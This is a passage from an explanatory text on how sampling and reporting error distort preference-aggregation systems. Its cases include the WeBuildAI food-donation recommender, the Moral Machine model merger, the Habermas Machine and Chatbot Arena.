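The two halves also contain different people, so their results can differ even if every report is accurate. To measure reporting error separately, a developer would need to ask the same people twice and compare the results of the two rounds.

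### Common ground from a sample of votes

Such differences come from *sampling error*, which arises when a rule has data on only some of the people or options. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies sampling error in systems that look for a statement a divided population can accept. Nobody can ask every person about every possible statement, because a language model can write an endless number of them.

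They define common ground by what minorities can block. For example, a group with 30% of the people can block a statement if everyone in the group prefers the same set of more than 70% of all possible statements to it. A statement that no group can block is in the *proportional veto core*. With limited information, a rule can only come close, so they add a margin $\epsilon$ to the 70%. A statement that needs a smaller margin to avoid being blocked is better common ground. The number of sampled statements and answers their algorithm needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the margin takes about four times as many. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

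In their experiments, ChatGPT generated both the statements and the preferences of many imagined people. Each voting rule was given a small sample of people and statements and picked one of the statements. The researchers' algorithm reliably found statements that needed only a small margin. Plurality and the Schulze rule, which is pairwise-majority-consistent, sometimes chose statements that needed a large one. Statements that a language model wrote to serve as common ground also did well, but much less so when the model was poorly matched to the population.

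Sampling causes some of the Schulze rule's poor choices, but the rule can also choose poorly with complete information about everyone. Chooi and colleagues give the example of 99 neutral statements that voters consider interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze rule chooses it.

Every preference given to the rules was accurate, so none of these failures involves misreporting. Sampling error comes from leaving out people and statements, so it shrinks as a random sample grows. It would disappear if everyone could judge every statement, but shared misreadings would remain.

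## Systems that aggregate measured or predicted preferences

Outside experiments like these, people who run a system usually see only one result. But a few teams have published enough for us to trace where error enters their systems and how the aggregation rule affects it.

### Choosing who receives donated food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Employees called dispatchers decide where each donation goes. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that recommends recipients to the dispatchers. Kahng and colleagues had this system in mind when they compared the Borda count with pairwise majority.

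Three employees, six donors, eight staff members of recipient organisations and six volunteers took part (counting a couple who answered together as one). In a one-hour session, each made 40 to 50 choices between two invented recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. Thirteen later answered another 50 to 100. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gives to each feature. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule and compared it with the model fitted to their choices. Ten preferred the fitted model and five preferred their own rule.

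Lee and colleagues combined the models' rankings by Borda count, partly because it has been proven to tolerate noisy predictions. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 90%, but the published figures for individuals are lower. Lee and colleagues tested the fitted models of 14 participants on 50 new comparisons each. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 94% and averaged 83%. The average would have been only 86% even if everyone had chosen the more accurate of their two models. For $\kappa = 10$, lowering the accuracy from 90% to 83% raises the Borda lead that is safe in a large group from about five places to seven. Seven places is still a modest lead among the 380 eligible recipients, so the lower accuracy only slightly weakens the case for Borda.

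Some of the measured error may come from participants answering inconsistently. If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, as people did in the controversial kidney cases, a perfect model of that person's preferences would predict only 86% of their answers. Lee and colleagues noticed low accuracy among participants who said they had applied their rules inconsistently. But inconsistency can't explain all of the error, because one volunteer's fitted model predicted only 56% of their answers, close to chance, while a rule the volunteer had written predicted 80% of the same answers.

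High accuracy doesn't prove that a model captures someone's values. One employee's choices put most weight on travel time, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, while her written rule favoured recipients in poorer areas. She kept the fitted model. A participant from a recipient organisation chose his written rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought that principles should decide policy and didn't trust his case-by-case answers, so more comparisons would only have made the fitted model better at predicting answers he didn't endorse.

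The participants also set the voting weights. On average they gave employees 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each of the three employees therefore has about 15%, and each donor less than 2%. With these weights, averaging the 23 models reduces independent error only about as much as averaging 12 equally weighted models would. If an employee's model misplaces a recipient by 50 places, the recipient's average position moves by almost eight places, compared with less than one for a donor's model.

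Lee and colleagues ran the program on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with the dispatchers' decisions. They measured inequality on a scale where 0 means that all recipients get the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets everything. The dispatchers scored 68, the program 42 and a random choice of recipients 32. Random choice was the most equal of the three, so greater equality doesn't show that the program's errors are small. Other results are harder to attribute to noise. The program's median recipient was in an area with a poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% for the dispatchers, and its median delivery was slightly shorter. The program evidently followed the participants' priorities to some extent, but these comparisons can't show how many recommendations would change if it had everyone's true rankings.

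As of 2019, the researchers' next step was to try the system in daily operation. Procaccia's university lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) illustrates the system's performance with the same historical data.

### Merging 1.3 million voters into one model

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) merged its models of individual voters into one model in advance, because a self-driving car in an emergency has no time to run a million models. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should spare. The site had collected 18.3 million comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

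The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, such as the numbers of different kinds of people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They estimated a list of weights $\beta_i$ for each visitor and averaged the lists:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i.$$

The car would then choose the outcome with the highest score under $\hat\beta$.

A visitor's 14 answers can't determine 23 weights, so many different lists of weights will usually fit them perfectly. Averaging 1.3 million lists can still remove most of the resulting error if it is random, and Noothigattu and colleagues expect it to cancel much of the noise from careless or poorly informed visitors. Averaging would not remove an error that most visitors shared, for example if the site's pictures led them to overlook whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

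After the merger, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The merged model treats each outcome's utility as its score plus random variation, which is the same size for every outcome. If outcome $a$ has a higher score than $b$, any ranking with $a$ above $b$ is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. So $a$ does at least as well as $b$ on first places, on Borda points and in head-to-head contests. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, for instance, 69% of voters prefer the first outcome to the second, 69% prefer the second to the third, and 84% prefer the first to the third. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring outcome wins, or at least ties, under every rule that treats all options equally, treats all voters equally and never penalises an option for moving up a ballot.

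The rules give the same result because they are applied to scores already averaged across voters. The 23 ballots on the biased manager formed a cycle, but a single set of average scores always ranks the three answers. Averaging is itself an aggregation rule that favours the outcome with the highest average estimated utility.

Those estimates depend on how consistently people answer, because the model assumes the same amount of randomness for everyone. Suppose 60 people spare pedestrians 84% of the time, and 40 people spare passengers 98% of the time. The fitted utility gaps are 0.99 in favour of pedestrians and 2.05 in favour of passengers, so the average is

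$$0.6 \times 0.99 - 0.4 \times 2.05 = -0.23.$$

The merged model spares the passengers, although 60% of the people and 51% of the reports favour the pedestrians. This may be reasonable if the majority cares less about the choice, but if they only answered more carelessly, measurement error has reversed the outcome.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the merged model on 3,000 cases. It chose the same outcome as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Both methods start from the same estimated weights, so the test measures what is lost by merging the models but can't detect errors in the estimates.

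To study those errors, the researchers simulated 20 voters with known weights on ten features. A Borda count over the fitted models picked the right winner out of five options 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. They couldn't repeat this test on the Moral Machine data because nobody knows the visitors' true weights. The real data have far fewer comparisons per person but far more people, so the simulated figures are weak evidence of how accurate the real result is.

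Noothigattu and colleagues also cite later work by Kim and colleagues, who predicted visitors' choices more accurately by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. The assumption helps when each person gives few answers, but it pulls an unusual visitor's estimated weights towards the typical ones.

### A minority's share of an average

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that averaging can disadvantage a minority even when everyone reports their weights without error. In their model, a majority and a minority each have one list of weights, which we can draw as two arrows of equal length. If the minority is a share $\alpha$ of the population and the angle between the arrows is $\theta$, the average lies at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's arrow, where

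$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\theta}.$$

If choices come from all directions equally often, the groups disagree on a share $\theta/\pi$ of them. The minority gets its way in a share $\psi/\theta$ of those disputes:

| Minority's share of people | Groups disagree on 33% of choices | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 21% | 13% |
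| 40% | 39% | 37% | 34% | 26% |

The shortfall is small when the groups mostly agree and large when they mostly disagree. But a separate majority vote on each choice would give this minority no influence, so the criticism applies only if the standard is proportional influence.

Random error can make the shortfall worse, because the minority's estimated weights shrink if it answers less consistently. When a 30% minority disagrees with the majority on half of all choices, halving its estimated weights cuts the share of disputes it wins from 26% to 13%. Deliberate misreporting is worse still. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose a false report that gives it the average it wants, and that it wins all the disputes in every stable outcome (a pure-strategy equilibrium).

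A system can also pick one person at random for each decision and follow that person's preference. This gives a 30% minority its way in 30% of disputes and leaves nobody a reason to lie. But it doesn't average out errors. If people's reports are wrong 14% of the time, the decision goes against the chosen person's true preference 14% of the time, regardless of the group's size.

### Predicting votes on draft statements

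The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, helps small groups agree on a statement about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, typically in groups of five. Each person writes an opinion, averaging 65 words. One language model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions, and a smaller model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

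The system repeats the process to produce several statements, which the participants rank themselves. They then write criticisms of the top-ranked statement, and the system uses these to draft revised statements for a second round.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares chains of head-to-head wins. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win, and an option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Kahng and colleagues list the method as pairwise-majority consistent, so their theorem that noise can reverse clear majorities applies to it.

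Tessler and colleagues had a good reason not to use Borda. The 16 drafts often include near copies of one another, which can change a Borda result. Suppose three people prefer draft A to draft B and two prefer B to A. A wins under both Borda and Schulze. If a slightly worse copy of B is added, and everyone ranks it just below B, the Borda scores become 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for the copy. B now wins under Borda, while A still wins under Schulze. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives resistance to strategic voting as a second reason for choosing Schulze.

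With only five voters, chance errors matter more than in the large groups the theorem covers. If each predicted comparison is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, the predictions reverse a true 3–2 majority 38% of the time, a 4–1 majority 21% of the time and a unanimous preference 10% of the time. Misranking two nearly identical options does little harm, since people will be about equally happy with either. Shared errors could do more harm because one model predicts all five rankings. If it overrates a certain style of writing, it may do so for everyone in the group.

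Unlike most such systems, the Habermas Machine allows its predicted rankings to be checked against real ones, because people rank some of the same statements. According to the explainer, the researchers tested predictions of both individual rankings and the combined result. Their small model did significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that they had not trained for the task, and Gemini did better than chance. But in normal use people rank only the winners of the simulated elections, so if a prediction error eliminates the statement they would have liked best, they never see it.

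Participants preferred the finished statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were other participants, not professionals. They preferred the revised statements to the initial ones in about two thirds of cases. These results support the process as a whole, including the drafting and the criticisms, but don't show how well the simulated election works on its own.

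### Public rankings of AI answers

AI developers also ask the public directly, as OpenAI did in its collective alignment exercise. The reliability of that exercise's Borda ranking for a single request depends on how many people ranked the four answers. If 20 people rank them and all 24 possible rankings are equally common in the population, the gap between two answers' average positions has a standard error of 0.4 places, so a lead of half a place could easily disappear with 20 different people.

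Comparing each participant's ratings of criteria with their ranking of answers provides a partial check on both. If someone gives a high rating to "state a clear moral objection" but ranks the answer with the clearest objection last, one of the two reports may be wrong, or the person may have cared about something the criteria left out.

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena collect far more votes. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The leaderboard then fits Bradley-Terry scores to these votes. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning, so a model that leads another by 20 points wins about 53% of their contests.

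If 20% of votes flip at random, a 20-point lead on a leaderboard shrinks to about 12 points, and establishing the lead with the same confidence takes 2.8 times as many votes.

A small directional error does more damage. Suppose one visitor in ten always picks the longer answer without reading either, and the weaker model always writes the longer one. The weaker model then wins 52% of the votes, and its 20-point deficit becomes a 17-point lead.

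### How the builders could measure the effect of error

To find out how much error changed a result, a team needs either a known right answer or a second measurement of the same people. Some second measurements would take little extra work. A Moral Machine session had 13 dilemmas, and repeating one of them would have given the researchers over a million pairs of answers for estimating the rate of random error. A leaderboard's operators could show some visitors the same two answers again with the sides reversed. The Habermas Machine's developers could ask a few groups to rank all 16 drafts, then compare the actual winner with the predicted one.

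For the food-donation program, the researchers could refit each person's model to random samples of that person's answers, rerun the past donations, and count how often the top twelve recipients change. This would show how sensitive the recommendations are to the particular answers people gave. It would not detect an influence on all of a person's comparisons, such as the employee's focus on travel time. But 15 participants expressed their priorities both as comparisons and as a written rule, so running the same donations through both versions would show how much the method of asking changes who gets the food.
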